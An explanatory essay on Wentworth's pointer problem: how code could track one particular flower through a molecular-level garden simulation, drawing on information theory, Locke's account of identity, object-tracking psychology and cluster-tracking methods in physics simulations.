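# The pointer problem: specifying a particular flower in a molecular-level world model

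## What does it mean to point at a flower in a molecular simulation?

The pointer problem is how to write a rule that picks out one particular thing, such as a flower, in a model that lists only the world's smallest parts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), posed it as a garden puzzle in his 2020 post *Pointing to a Flower*.

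Wentworth imagines a molecular dynamics program simulating a whole garden. Such a program stores a position and a velocity for every atom, calculates the forces between the atoms, moves them forward by a small time step, and repeats. The step is usually about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. At any moment the program's memory holds a long table of numbers, and nothing in the table marks which atoms make up a flower, or even that there are flowers.

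At time zero, a user draws a boundary around one flower and gives no further input. At any later time, the code should be able to compute a bounding box around the flower, render a picture of it with the background removed, and list all the particles currently inside it. Meanwhile, the flower will move, grow and replace most of its molecules. If it dies and rots until nothing distinguishable remains, the code may return an error. Wentworth's standard for success is that the code should capture "roughly the same notion of 'this flower' that a human would".

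The puzzle isolates one part of a larger problem. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties of reasoning from inside the world, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an agent smaller than its world cannot model that world in full detail and has to think in terms of objects like tables and chairs. They list the connection between such a high-level model and a more detailed one as an open problem. The levels do not line up neatly and may contradict each other, and standard probability theory gives no good account of moving between them. Demski and Garrabrant add that everything humans value seems to exist only in the high-level models, which is why a puzzle about a flower interests people who worry about AI goals. Wentworth's garden example assumes enough memory for a complete low-level model, but the step from that model to the flower is still missing.

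### The pointer as a function

Wentworth states the task in words. In symbols, let $s_t$ be the state of the simulation at step $t$, meaning the position and velocity of each of its $N$ particles, and let $B_0$ be the initial boundary, the line the user drew. A pointer is then a function

$$P(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T;\; B_0;\; t) = R_t \ \text{ or an error,}$$

where $R_t$ is the set of particles that belong to the flower at step $t$, and $R_0$ has to match the drawing.

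All three of the requested outputs follow from $R_t$. The list of particles is $R_t$ itself. The bounding box runs from the smallest to the largest coordinate among its members, in each of the three directions. The picture is whatever a renderer produces from those particles and no others. (The function could just as well return a region of space, from which the code reads off the particles. The difference matters only for oddities such as the air between two petals, which a region may take in and a list can leave out.)

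The code receives the exact state of every molecule but only one drawing of the flower. It has no labels on later frames and no training examples of flowers, and no variable in the simulator represents a flower.

At each step there are $2^N$ possible sets of particles, and the drawing selects one only at step zero. A rule that returned the flower at step zero and a passing beetle at step one would agree with the drawing. The physics doesn't exclude that rule either, because the simulator moves the atoms correctly however we group them. The pointer therefore has to specify how $R_1$ is related to $R_0$.

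As written, the function takes the whole history as input, including steps after $t$. A stricter pointer would use only $s_0$ to $s_t$. The difference matters for borderline parts of the flower. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a single cell, which people may want to count as part of the flower if it goes on to replicate, and may not mind leaving out if it is about to die. A pointer that uses the whole history can take into account which happened, while one that uses only the past must rely on a prediction or give an answer that is corrected later.

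Wentworth has the whole-history version in mind. He pictures the boundary as a surface in four-dimensional spacetime, with the user's drawing as its slice at time zero. In a deterministic simulator, the two versions differ less than they seem to, because the present state and the simulator's rules determine everything that follows. Given those rules and enough computing time, a past-only pointer could be used to simulate the garden's future. A gardener can't do that with a real garden, so they need a past-only pointer.

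### Kind, individual and condition

The question "Can a computer find the flower?" could refer to three different tasks. One is recognising a kind, which means deciding whether a given region contains a flower. Another is re-identifying an individual, which means using a history and a drawing to work out where this particular flower is now. The third is judging condition, which means scoring how well a flower is doing once someone has found the region it is in. Wentworth's puzzle is only about re-identification.

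Recognising a flower, pointing to it and scoring its condition are different tasks. If two daisies grown from cuttings of one plant stand side by side, a recogniser should give the same answer for both, but a pointer that swaps them has failed. If the chosen daisy then wilts into a brown twist, a recogniser that learned from fresh blooms may well miss it, and the daisy's condition score should drop. The pointer should still return the daisy's region, because the twist is the same flower. Anyone who wants this daisy to thrive needs a score to measure its condition and a pointer to ensure that the score is for this daisy and not the one next to it.

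The discussion under *Pointing to a Flower* shows how easily people confuse the tasks. One commenter called the puzzle a fairly small extension of image recognition, which neural networks had nearly solved. Wentworth replied that those networks cannot distinguish two similar-looking flowers without extra training, and that they treat flowers as different only if they look different. He added that the puzzle provides no training data except the one boundary. The commenter responded that face-identification systems are good enough to authorise payments without having trained on the faces in question, and that commercial trackers use history and continuity, so they do not mix up twins.

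The objection to the claim about software is fair, since software can already re-identify things from camera images. But a face-identification system has learned what to compare from many other faces, and a tracker is built on the assumption that a scene consists of bodies that persist from one frame to the next. The puzzle remains because, in the molecular garden, the persisting body is what the code has to find.

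### Why the question is asked "in principle"

Wentworth asks how anyone could write the code "even in principle", and he needs the qualification because of the number of atoms involved. A fresh flower is mostly water, and a gram of water has about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ molecules of three atoms each, so a one-gram flower has roughly $10^{23}$ atoms. Even a tiny flower of ten milligrams would have about $10^{21}$, and the simulation also includes the rest of the garden.

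*TweTriS* (Tchipev, Seckler and colleagues, 2019) reports what still appears to be the largest molecular simulation by particle count, with $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ particles, run on a German supercomputer. As liquid xenon, that many atoms fill a cube 11.8 micrometres wide, about the width of a small plant cell. The one-gram flower has about five billion times as many atoms. The simulated particles were also simple balls that attract and repel one another according to a short formula, with none of the chemistry that keeps a plant alive.

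Simulations with more realistic physics can handle fewer atoms. Suo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy*, reached 1.62 trillion atoms with forces that they say are as accurate as quantum-mechanical calculations. The run modelled copper on 45,000 processors, according to the list of record runs in Lee and Choudhary (2026), *Scaling a Universal Graph Neural Network Force Field to Billions of Atoms*. A few months earlier, Razakh (2025) had reported 1.23 trillion atoms with a neural network supplying the forces. For water, Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated 466 billion atoms on its Frontier machine, with every atom interacting with every other at any distance. The laboratory's *Breaking benchmarks* calls this the largest system ever modelled. That can only be true among simulations with such long-range forces, since the xenon-like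 run had 45 times as many particles.

Biological simulations are smaller still. *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023), a review of molecular dynamics in drug discovery, puts the largest at about a billion atoms. One models a stretch of DNA around a single gene, and another models a coronavirus inside a respiratory droplet. The Oak Ridge team still only hoped to simulate a whole cell in atomic detail, even a minimal one.

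Time is the worse obstacle. Lee and Choudhary estimate that their desk-side computer would take about 4.9 years to simulate a billion atoms for one picosecond, or a thousand steps. Much faster hardware exists for small systems. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, in *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier*, reports a chip with one processor core per atom that runs 699,000 steps a second for 800,000 atoms of tantalum. At a femtosecond a step, simulating one day would still take that chip nearly four million years. Adding processors makes it possible to simulate more atoms, but the steps still have to happen one after another.

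According to Tchipev and colleagues, the largest simulation grew from 5 billion particles in 2000 to their own 21 trillion in 2019, doubling about every 19 months. At that pace, simulations would be large enough to hold the one-gram flower around 2070. Even this estimate, which considers only size, is probably optimistic, because the record seems not to have moved since 2019.

Wentworth did not expect a test on a simulated flower any time soon. His question would remain even if a programmer had an unlimited computer running the finished garden simulation. The programmer still couldn't write code to specify the flower, because nobody has defined $R_t$. People can test a definition on something much smaller than a flower.

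### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

Wentworth's own answer is to look for the flower's boundary in how information travels from the flower to the rest of the garden. This relies on three ideas from information theory, and a single bit can illustrate all three.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits. For a variable $A$ that takes the value $a$ with probability $p(a)$,

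$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads only 10% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of tails is usually right. A coin with tails on both sides has zero.

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A),$$

where $H(B \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $B$ that remains, on average, for someone who has learned $A$. Let $A$ be a fair bit, and let a careless machine copy it to $B$, getting it wrong 10% of the time. Taken alone, $B$ is also a fair bit, so $H(B) = 1$. For someone who knows $A$, the only open question is whether the machine slipped, and that is worth 0.47 bits. So $I(A;B) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. The copy is right nine times out of ten and carries only a little over half the information, since nobody can tell which copies are the bad ones.

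Now let a second machine, equally careless, copy $B$ to $C$. $A$ and $C$ differ when exactly one of the machines slips, which happens 18% of the time, and they share about 0.32 bits. They are clearly not independent. But someone who already knows $B$ learns nothing more about $C$ from being told $A$, because whatever $A$ has to do with $C$ went through $B$. This is conditional independence: $A$ and $C$ are independent given $B$ when

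$$p(a, c \mid b) = p(a \mid b)\,p(c \mid b),$$

or, which comes to the same thing, when the mutual information between $A$ and $C$ is zero once $B$ is known. Exactly the same numbers come out if $B$ is the original and $A$ and $C$ are two separate copies of it, so the pattern covers common causes as well as chains.

Longer chains lose information quickly. After ten noisy copies, the last bit shares less than a hundredth of a bit of information with the first. Something similar plausibly holds in a garden. The pattern of veins in a petal today gives a great deal of information about the pattern tomorrow, but the exact position of one cell in that petal gives almost none about the air by the far fence, because a great many jostling molecules lie in between.

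All of these quantities need probabilities, but in a single run of a deterministic simulator each variable takes only one value, so every entropy is zero. *Pointing to a Flower* offers three possible sources of uncertainty: fundamentally random physics, such as quantum noise; deterministic physics with random initial conditions; or an observer in the garden who does not know the low-level details. Wentworth thought the observer was the obvious choice, but that makes the information depend on what the observer already knows. If an observer knows every vein in a petal and how the petal will change, today's veins give them no information about tomorrow's, although the plant itself is no different. Wentworth was not fully satisfied with this choice, since even a mind that knew the position of every molecule should be able to use the idea of a flower.

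## What must the pointer survive?

The garden keeps changing after the user draws the line. *Pointing to a Flower* lists four things the code has to handle: molecular turnover, motion, growth, and similar-looking flowers. Each rules out an easy way of finding the flower again. Suppose the user draws the line around a poppy bud in a pot on Monday morning.

**Turnover.** Wentworth says that most of a flower's molecules turn over regularly. The roots take up water, and the flower loses it to the air. The flower's cells burn some of the sugar they get from the leaves and release the carbon as carbon dioxide. Nobody thinks this gives the gardener a new flower, so the pointer can't identify the flower by its particular molecules.

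**Motion.** Wentworth wants the code to work even when the flower moves through space or relative to other flowers. On Tuesday the gardener carries the pot from the greenhouse to the terrace and puts a geranium where it stood. Code that had stored the bud's coordinates would now return a piece of geranium. Storing its position among its neighbours ("third from the left") would also fail if the flowers were rearranged.

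**Growth.** On Wednesday the bud opens. The two green sepals that enclosed it drop off, and crumpled red petals unfold to several times the bud's width. A few days later the petals fall too, leaving a green seed capsule. The pointer therefore can't rely on shape, size, colour or the number of particles. It also has to stop including some parts. The sepals were inside Monday's line, but few people would count them as part of the flower once they are lying on the soil.

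**Similar flowers.** By Friday, a second bud has come up in the same pot. It looks just like the bud the user drew around on Monday, but that bud has since grown and looks different. Code that searches for the best match to the original sample would therefore pick the wrong flower.

### Stranger tests

Wentworth also tried several quick definitions of the flower and kept the counterexamples as tests for any better one. Some of them concern objects nothing like a poppy. A user might draw the line around a lump of fused glass left by an old bonfire. Anyone in the garden could keep track of the lump for a week without ever having seen another like it, so the code can't depend on having other examples to compare. It also can't depend on DNA or cell membranes, since glass has neither. DNA would also fail to tell apart plants grown from cuttings of the same plant, since they share it.

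In another test, someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water. In air, the flower is much denser than the gas around it, so code could find its edge by looking for the drop in density. Under water, most of that contrast disappears because the flower is mostly water, but a person looking into the bucket can still easily see where the flower is.

The last of these tests is a laboratory technique called expansion microscopy, which physically enlarges a specimen so that an ordinary microscope can show details otherwise too small for it. *Expansion microscopy* (Gao, Asano and Boyden, 2017) describes the steps. The scientist first treats the tissue with chemicals that fix its molecules in place, then attaches anchors to the molecules of interest. Next, a gel forms a mesh around and between those molecules, with gaps of a few nanometres. Heat or enzymes then break down whatever would resist stretching.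 Finally, the scientist adds water, and the gel swells and pulls the anchored molecules apart evenly in every direction.

The process breaks the cells' membranes into fragments and moves every molecule away from its neighbours. Gao and colleagues compare it to drawing a picture on a balloon and blowing it up, which moves the specks of ink apart but keeps the picture the same. The usual gel expands the specimen to about 4.5 times its length in each direction and about 100 times its volume, leaving it roughly 99% water. Lengths measured over tens to hundreds of micrometres are wrong by only 1–4%. *Beyond 4×* (Passmore, Serweta and Kapitein, 2026) reviews newer methods that expand specimens further.

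Plant tissue is harder to swell than animal tissue because its cells have stiff walls. In *Super-resolution expansion microscopy in plant roots*, Gallei, Truckenbrodt and colleagues (2025) dissolved the walls with a mixture of enzymes, then digested the proteins that still held the tissue together. Root tips of thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists use as a model, swelled to 3.9 times their original length, with distortions of about 5% or less. In earlier attempts, the plant's ovules and seeds, which form inside the flower, swelled unevenly, by a factor of 1.2 to 2. Wentworth's swollen flower is still an extrapolation from results like these, but a less speculative one than it used to be.

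Wentworth assumes that the swollen flower is still the same flower. If so, the pointer can't rely on intact cells and can only follow the arrangement of the parts. But people could reasonably disagree. *Expanding boundaries*, a guide to the technique for cell biologists, describes the swollen gel as a "facsimile", or copy, of the specimen. The answer may even depend on which version of the technique is used. In the original 2015 version, the gel retained labels that scientists had attached to the tissue, whereas in a later version it retains the tissue's own proteins. It would be more forgivable for a pointer to lose the swollen flower than to lose a wilted poppy.

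### Careless drawings and rotten flowers

People draw imprecisely, so the user's line might cut off the tip of a sepal and take in some air and a greenfly. If the code followed the line exactly, it would have to keep tracking the greenfly after the greenfly walked off. Requiring $R_0$ to match the drawing is therefore too strict, and a good pointer would treat the drawing as a strong hint. In the comments on his post, Wentworth says that a drawing can be "good enough", since only some boundaries mark out a sensible object and the code can move to the nearest one.

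The corrections have to be small. Someone who draws neatly around one petal probably means the petal, so code that enlarged the line to include the whole flower would be wrong. How much the code may change the line depends on which boundaries count as sensible, and deciding which ones do is most of the problem.

Sometimes the flower no longer exists, and the pointer has nothing to return. Suppose the gardener cuts the poppy and drops it on the compost heap. Fungi digest it, rain washes some of it away, and worms carry off the rest. By the following summer its atoms are still in the simulation, many of them in the heap, but no set of them is the flower. The only correct result is then an error. Code that always returned something would return a region of compost, and the user would have no way to tell that it wasn't the flower.

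The pointer mustn't return the error too early, though. By Wentworth's rule, death alone isn't enough, since a dead poppy pressed in a book still exists. Rotting has no sharp end, so two sensible pointers might return the error for the same flower a week apart. One commenter also wanted the code to answer "N/A" where people's own judgement breaks down, as it may when something copies the flower exactly. That message would need to be different from the one for a rotted poppy, because everyone agrees that a rotted poppy is gone, while people disagree about which flower is the original one after an exact copy is made.

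### Whose notion of the flower?

All the verdicts so far come from asking what a person would say, because Wentworth's standard is roughly the human notion of "this flower". The standard applies only to what the code returns, so the code can work in a way that no human mind does.

The word "roughly" is necessary because the code must classify every atom at every step as part of the flower or not, and people have no opinion about most of those classifications. A gardener wouldn't know whether to count a water molecule halfway through a pore in a petal. They could check the bounding box and the picture but not the list of particles. Two pointers might therefore differ on trillions of atoms and both meet the standard.

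People also disagree about things they can see. When the petals fall, a florist would say that the poppy is over. A botanist might answer that the capsule is the flower's ovary, which has kept growing, so part of the flower is still on the stalk. One commenter concluded that the puzzle has no objectively correct answer, because it depends on why someone is keeping track of the flower. Wentworth replied that there can still be a correct algorithm, whose answer is ambiguous in the cases where people are unsure. That is a fair defence, but it makes the standard harder to meet, because the code must match people's doubts as well as their confident answers.

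### Locke's oak

A programmer could work from a description of the human notion of identity. John Locke offered one in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694.

For Locke, a mass of matter stays the same mass however its atoms are jumbled, but it becomes a different mass if one atom leaves or joins. An oak that grows from a seedling into a great tree and then loses its branches to a saw has been many different masses, but it is still the same oak. Locke explains that "same" applies to two different things here. A mass is just particles that hold together somehow, whereas an oak is an organisation of parts that takes in and distributes nourishment, and so keeps producing wood, bark and leaves. The plant stays the same for as long as that one life continues, even though the life passes to new particles as they join.

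This accounts for both turnover and growth, and it suggests that a new molecule starts to belong to the plant when the living organisation takes it up. It also distinguishes similar flowers. Locke holds that one thing can't have two beginnings, so two poppies that sprouted in different spots can't be the same plant.

A programmer still couldn't use Locke's account to find the flower. The simulator's table has no entry for life or nourishment, just as it has none for flowers, so the code would have to find those first. Life in Locke's sense also belongs to the whole plant, so it doesn't determine where the flower stops and the stalk begins. And a pointer that tracked life would lose the flower too soon. On Locke's account, the pressed poppy is no longer the same living thing, and the swollen flower stopped being one when the scientist fixed it. Yet someone may keep the pressed poppy for forty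 years as the flower a friend gave them.

Locke compares an animal to a watch, which is also an organisation of parts fitted to an end, but is moved by a force from outside. So perhaps organisation can keep an object the same over time even without life. That would not cover the lump of bonfire glass, though, because unlike a watch it has no purpose.

Using Locke here raises a further difficulty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *personal identity* entry takes him to believe, though he isn't clear about it, that what counts as one individual depends on its kind. The line the user drew on Monday went around both a poppy and a mass of matter. These have different futures, and the drawing doesn't show which one the user meant. Wentworth's instructions to the code identify which one only because they use the word "flower".

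### Following identical crosses

Locke described what people count as the same thing, and psychologists have tested what people can keep track of. *Object persistence in philosophy and psychology* (2007) points out that both fields keep returning to the same themes, such as continuity in space and time and how an object survives changes in its properties.

The best-known test began with *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988). Seven students looked at ten identical white crosses on a black screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved about at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the middle. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the student had to press a key if that cross was a target. By then, only their history distinguished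 the targets from the other crosses.

The students caught 97.9% of the flashes on the target when they had one to track, and still caught 85.6% when they had five. They pressed the key wrongly, after a flash on a cross that was not a target, on only 4.9% of the trials. With five targets, individual error rates ranged from 6% to 28%.

Pylyshyn and Storm suspected that people follow all the targets at once. Alternatively, people might attend to the targets one at a time, remember where each one is, and later return to whichever cross is nearest to that spot. For a second experiment, they designed a display on which this nearest-cross rule would do badly, with four targets among eight crosses that moved faster and stayed closer together. They calculated that, on the actual animations, the rule would succeed less than 8% of the time even if attention moved at the fastest speed anyone had reported,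 or less than 20% if the rule also predicted where each target was heading. A more generous simulation, which let the rule find lost targets again by luck, reached about 40%. The eleven people in the experiment correctly identified 87% of the flashes on targets.

Researchers still disagree about whether this rules out attending to the targets one at a time, since attention that switches between them fast enough might manage the task. The answer doesn't matter for the pointer problem, because either way people followed individual crosses that no feature told apart. The crosses had no lasting matter either, because the computer redrew them for every frame. The task therefore includes three of Wentworth's four requirements (turnover, motion and identical neighbours) but not growth.

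To explain the result, Pylyshyn and Storm proposed that the visual system has a small number of "pointers", a word they borrowed from computing. Each pointer lets other mental processes find an object and look up its colour or shape, but contains no description of the object itself. Wentworth wants something close to this from the code.

Later work found limits. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, Pylyshyn reported that people who track the targets successfully are poor at recalling which target is which. They know that a cross is one of the four targets, but not which one. This would be a serious weakness in a pointer to "this flower", but it does little harm when there is only one target, because there are no others to confuse it with. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, adds that the number of objects people can track varies with the display, and that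 they can keep up with more positions than colours or shapes. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) describe a prominent theory that people match objects across a brief interruption mainly by where and when they appear.

So the human notion of "this one" may depend heavily on an unbroken path, which a simulator is well suited to provide. The nearest-cross rule failed because its stored positions were out of date. A simulator with one-femtosecond steps would keep positions nearly current, since a water molecule at room temperature moves only about 1/400 of its width per step.

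Unlike the garden, the screen was already divided into objects. Each cross was a bright figure on a black background, and Pylyshyn and Storm kept the crosses apart so there was never any doubt which was which, whereas poppies brush against each other and their petals overlap. The program behind the display also calculated a path for every cross, so the experimenters always knew the right answer, but the garden simulator calculates paths only for atoms, not for the poppy.

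## Why not keep a list of molecules or a region of space?

A programmer new to the problem would probably try one of three things: store a list of the molecules inside the user's line, store the line and later return whatever is inside it, or follow the dense lump of matter that the line enclosed. *Pointing to a Flower* rejects each with a single counterexample. The counterexamples are sound, but the definitions aren't equally bad. The list becomes wrong within seconds, whereas researchers routinely use something close to the third definition to follow droplets.

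### A list of molecules

The first definition sets $R_t = R_0$ at every step, so it follows something like Locke's mass of matter instead of his oak. How soon it fails depends on how fast the flower exchanges its matter. If every molecule of some type is equally likely to leave at any moment, the share of the list still in place after a time $t$ is

$$2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the time in which half of those molecules go.

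Water matters most, since it makes up most of the flower. According to *Stomatal behaviour and water relations in ferns and lycophytes*, dividing the water a leaf holds by the rate at which it loses water gives the time water stays in the leaf. The same calculation gives a rough estimate for a petal. *Variation in Petal and Leaf Wax Deposition Affects Cuticular Transpiration* cites a measured water permeability of $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ metres per second for cosmos petals. At 20°C and 50% humidity, the air just inside the petal's surface holds about 8.7 grams more water per cubic metre than the air outside. Multiplying the permeability by this difference gives a loss of 0.58 milligrams per second from each square metre of surface. A petal 0.2 millimetres thick holds about 200 grams of water per square metre and loses it from both sides, so a water molecule stays for two days on average, which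 is a half-life of 1.4 days. Two roses whose permeabilities are cited in the same paper would have half-lives of 1.0 and 2.3 days.

Leaves can be much slower. In *Delayed uptake and intra-tree distribution of 2H-labeled irrigation water*, researchers watered mature trees with labelled water, and by day 15 it made up 61% of the water in the beech leaves and 55% in the spruce needles. The other 39% in the beech leaves must have included some new, unlabelled water from the soil, so the original water's half-life was 11 days or less. But leaves are a poor guide to petals. In *Hydraulic differences between flowers and leaves are driven primarily by pressure-volume traits*, An, Roddy and colleagues (2023) compared flowers and leaves from ten species by weighing cut samples as they dried. The flowers lost water through their surfaces faster, which shortens the half-life, but they also stored more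 of it, which lengthens the half-life. The weather matters as well. *Mass spectrometry imaging of Arabidopsis thaliana with in vivo D2O labeling* suggests that thale cress plants that were losing very little water took many days to replace the water inside them.

*Combination of long-term 13CO2 labeling and isotopolog profiling allows turnover analysis* cites median protein turnover rates of 0.11 per day in thale cress leaves and 0.08 in barley. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by these rates gives half-lives of 6.3 and 8.7 days. But one thale cress protein involved in making vitamin B1 has a half-life of under nine hours, while about 13% of the proteins measured have half-lives of more than twelve days. Messenger RNA, the working copies that cells make of their genes, turns over faster. *Dynamics of mRNA fate during light stress and recovery* reports a median half-life of 24.1 minutes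 in mature thale cress leaves.

| On the original list | Half-life | Left after a day | After a week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA (thale cress leaf) | 24 minutes | none | none | none |
| Water (petal, estimated) | 1.4 days | 61% | 3% | 1 in 3 million |
| Median protein (thale cress leaf) | 6.3 days | 90% | 46% | 4% |
| Median protein (barley leaf) | 8.7 days | 92% | 57% | 9% |
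| Water (beech leaf) | at most 11 days | at most 94% | at most 64% | at most 15% |

The rows for protein and RNA need some care, because a protein that breaks down doesn't leave the plant. The cell reuses many of its pieces, so a list of atoms, which is what the simulator stores, would last longer than a list of proteins. Water does leave, and if a petal is nine-tenths water and loses no dry matter, the petal estimate implies that about an eighth of the listed mass would still be in the flower after a week.

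The list leaves out new water that comes up the stalk and still includes old water that has drifted into the garden. At the estimated rate, a one-gram flower loses about $2 \times 10^{17}$ water molecules a second, or nearly 200 at every step of the simulation. In a light breeze, a box drawn around all the listed molecules would reach the fence within seconds. Carbon escapes too. *Quantification of monoterpene emission sources of a conifer species* describes trees that took in labelled carbon dioxide for an afternoon. By the last hour, 77% of the carbon in one of their scent compounds carried the label, so carbon that entered the trees that day was already leaving as scent.

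The length of the list never changes, so nothing would cause the code to return an error even when the listed atoms were all over the garden. The same kind of list would work very well for the lump of bonfire glass, because the glass exchanges almost nothing with its surroundings.

### A fixed region

The second definition keeps the user's boundary fixed in place and returns whatever is inside it. It still works when the poppy's molecules are replaced, but it fails if the gardener moves the pot or a breeze bends the poppy.

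A fixed region is a good pointer to a place. One commenter on Wentworth's post observed that people can refer to "this cubic meter of air". Wentworth replied that if someone asks where that air is five minutes later, there is no natural answer, because "that air" could mean the same place, the same molecules, or a volume that the wind has carried along. The same question about a flower usually has a natural answer, but a fixed region gives that answer only while the flower stays still.

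If the programmer let the region move at the average velocity of the matter inside it, the region would drift up off the flower within a week or so. The cause would be the flow of water, which enters from the stalk and leaves through the petals, rather than the thermal motion of individual molecules, which almost entirely averages out over $10^{23}$ atoms. If a typical water molecule takes two days to travel two centimetres through the flower, the water has an average upward velocity of about a centimetre a day, even though the flower is standing still. The region would also stay the size of a bud after the bud had opened.

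### The connected dense region

The third definition returns the region of high density that connects to the original one through space and time. To find it, the code could divide the garden into tiny cubes and the week into short intervals, mark the cubes that are dense in each interval, and join marked cubes that are neighbours in space or follow one another in time. The flower is the joined group that contains the user's drawing.

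Defining the flower as a dense region of molecules is much better than keeping a list of molecules or a region of space. New molecules count as part of the flower once they enter the dense region, and the region can move or grow. Wentworth's counterexample is a flower in a bucket of water, where this definition would count all the water as part of the flower.

The definition fails before anyone fetches a bucket, though, because the flower is attached to a stalk. The stalk is about as dense as the flower and leads down to the roots, which touch damp soil, which touches the pot. The second bud in the pot is connected in the same way. The user drew a line across the stalk at time zero, but nothing in the definition keeps that boundary in place at the next step.

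Joining cubes through time makes this worse. If a bee lands on the poppy at noon, an unbroken dense path runs from the poppy to the bee and on to wherever the bee goes afterwards. The definition puts no direction on time, so the path also runs back to wherever the bee was that morning. The sepals that fell on Wednesday stay in the group too.

The programmer could not reliably isolate the flower by cutting the region wherever it narrows. That might remove the stalk, but it could also cut off petals, which narrow where they join the flower, and it might not separate two poppies that the wind has pressed together over a wide area.

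Astronomers have a version of the touching-flowers problem. In simulations, they often group particles into haloes, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, by how close together the particles are. Two haloes may therefore count as one group for a while and then separate. *Environmental Dependence of Dark Matter Halo Growth I* (2008) compares several fixes, including removing the link between the earlier group and the fragment that separates from it, rejoining the fragment to the group, and splitting the earlier group in two. *Constructing high-fidelity halo merger trees in AbacusSummit* (2021) matches each halo against two earlier snapshots, so that the code can recover the right history after a brief fly-by. Either approach might deal with the bee, but neither would help with the stalk, which is attached to the flower from the start.

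### Renewing the list

The natural fix is to update the list. Very little changes in a femtosecond, so the code could find $R_1$ from its overlap with $R_0$, then $R_2$ from its overlap with $R_1$, and so on. Commenters on Wentworth's post brought up the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. An updated list could keep tracking the ship instead of the discarded planks, as a fixed list would.

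But overlap is a way of comparing two sets, and the code has only one. Suppose it considers every possible set $C$ of particles at the next step and scores each by how much of the old list it contains:

$$\frac{|C \cap R_t|}{|R_t|}.$$

The flower scores 100%, but so does the whole garden. The programmer could penalise extra particles by dividing by everything that is in either set:

$$\frac{|C \cap R_t|}{|C \cup R_t|}.$$

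Now the only set that scores 100% is $R_t$ itself, and the code is back to the fixed list.

So the code needs a separate rule for admitting new molecules. It might admit any molecule within 0.3 nanometres of a current member, roughly the spacing between molecules in water. The list would then grow by one layer of molecules at each step. With one-femtosecond steps, it would spread at 300 kilometres a second and reach the bottom of a 30-centimetre stalk in a microsecond. Making each molecule wait an hour before admitting it would slow the spread but not stop it. Admitting a molecule when it enters the flower would be correct, but that rule requires already having the flower's boundary, which the list was supposed to provide.

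Even a rule that is almost right accumulates errors, because each new list keeps the mistakes of the last. Suppose the code renews the list once a second, and each time it swaps one in 100,000 of the listed atoms, chosen at random, for an atom of stalk. Each new list would overlap the previous one by 99.999%, but after a day, or 86,400 renewals, only 42% of the list would still be flower. The errors would stop building up if the code could check each new list against an edge that it could find without the old list, as it could for a droplet.

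### How simulators follow droplets and micelles

Roy and Das (2013), in *Dynamics and Growth of Droplets Close to the Two-Phase Coexistence Curve*, simulated liquid droplets forming in a vapour. Between collisions, the droplets stayed the same size while some of their particles left and others joined. Micelles, the tiny clumps that soap-like molecules form in water, behave similarly.

Anderson, Lorenz and Travesset (2008), in *Micellar Crystals in Solution from Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, simulated 500 polymer chains that gathered into micelles of about 16 chains each. After some 10 million steps, the micelles had settled into a regular lattice and only vibrated about their places. But about 7% of the chains moved between micelles every million steps, and any one chain would eventually wander through the entire box. If none came back, only about 16% of the chains on a list of one micelle's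 members would still be in it 25 million steps later, when the run ended. A fixed region would have worked well, though, because these micelles stayed in place.

Tracking usually takes two stages. The code first finds the clusters in each saved frame separately, usually by distance. Anderson and colleagues counted water-repelling beads as part of the same micelle if they were within 1.2 bead diameters of each other. *Control of encounter kinetics by chemically active droplets* (2025) uses 1.5 diameters and ignores droplets of fewer than 35 particles. The code then links clusters in successive frames by the members they share.

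The required overlap between clusters varies a good deal. *Condensation dynamics of sticky and anchored flexible biopolymers* (2025), a simulation of clusters forming on a DNA-like chain, links a cluster to a later one that contains at least 40% of its particles. *Optimising self-assembly through time-dependent interactions* (2016) requires a shared core of more than a third of the smaller cluster, and the larger cluster must be less than four times its size. One shared particle isn't enough there, because a particle can evaporate from one cluster and later stick to an unrelated one. For hydrogen clusters in metal, *Dynamic Formation of Preferentially Lattice Oriented, Self Trapped Hydrogen Clusters* (2023) counts a cluster as stable only if it keeps more than 60% of its atoms.

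These thresholds can give different answers for the same event. *Large scale molecular dynamics simulation of self-assembly processes* describes a micelle of 48 molecules that broke up within about a nanosecond. At the end there were two micelles, one of 24 molecules and one of 16, and 8 molecules loose in the water. If we compare the first frame with the last, the 40% rule gives the original micelle one successor, because 24 is half of 48 and 16 is only a third. The shared-core rule gives it two, provided both are above that method's minimum size. The 60% rule gives it none.

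Nakanishi and Hukushima (2025), in *Tracking Cluster Continuity and Dynamics in Time-Series Data*, simulated a long polymer with parts held together by small binding molecules, each of which switches between being able to bind and not. They used no threshold, so a cluster counted as a descendant if it inherited any of an earlier cluster's binding molecules. A lineage is a cluster with all its descendants. When the molecules switched slowly enough, the lineages appeared able to last forever and to spread along the entire polymer. This interested them as physics because it shows that structure can persist while its parts come and go. But such a lineage would be useless as a pointer, because it could start at one cluster and spread to the whole polymer.

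Even methods that start with the same clusters can track them differently. *Sussing Merger Trees* (2013) compared ten tracking codes on the same catalogues of dark-matter haloes. Each code gave a different result, although many of them were similar.

### Why these rules don't carry over to a flower

The linking rules differ, but they all depend on the code first finding the clusters in each frame. This works for droplets because a droplet is a dense clump surrounded by thinner material, so a distance cut-off comes close to defining one. Small linking errors don't build up, because the next frame still contains a droplet with a clear edge.

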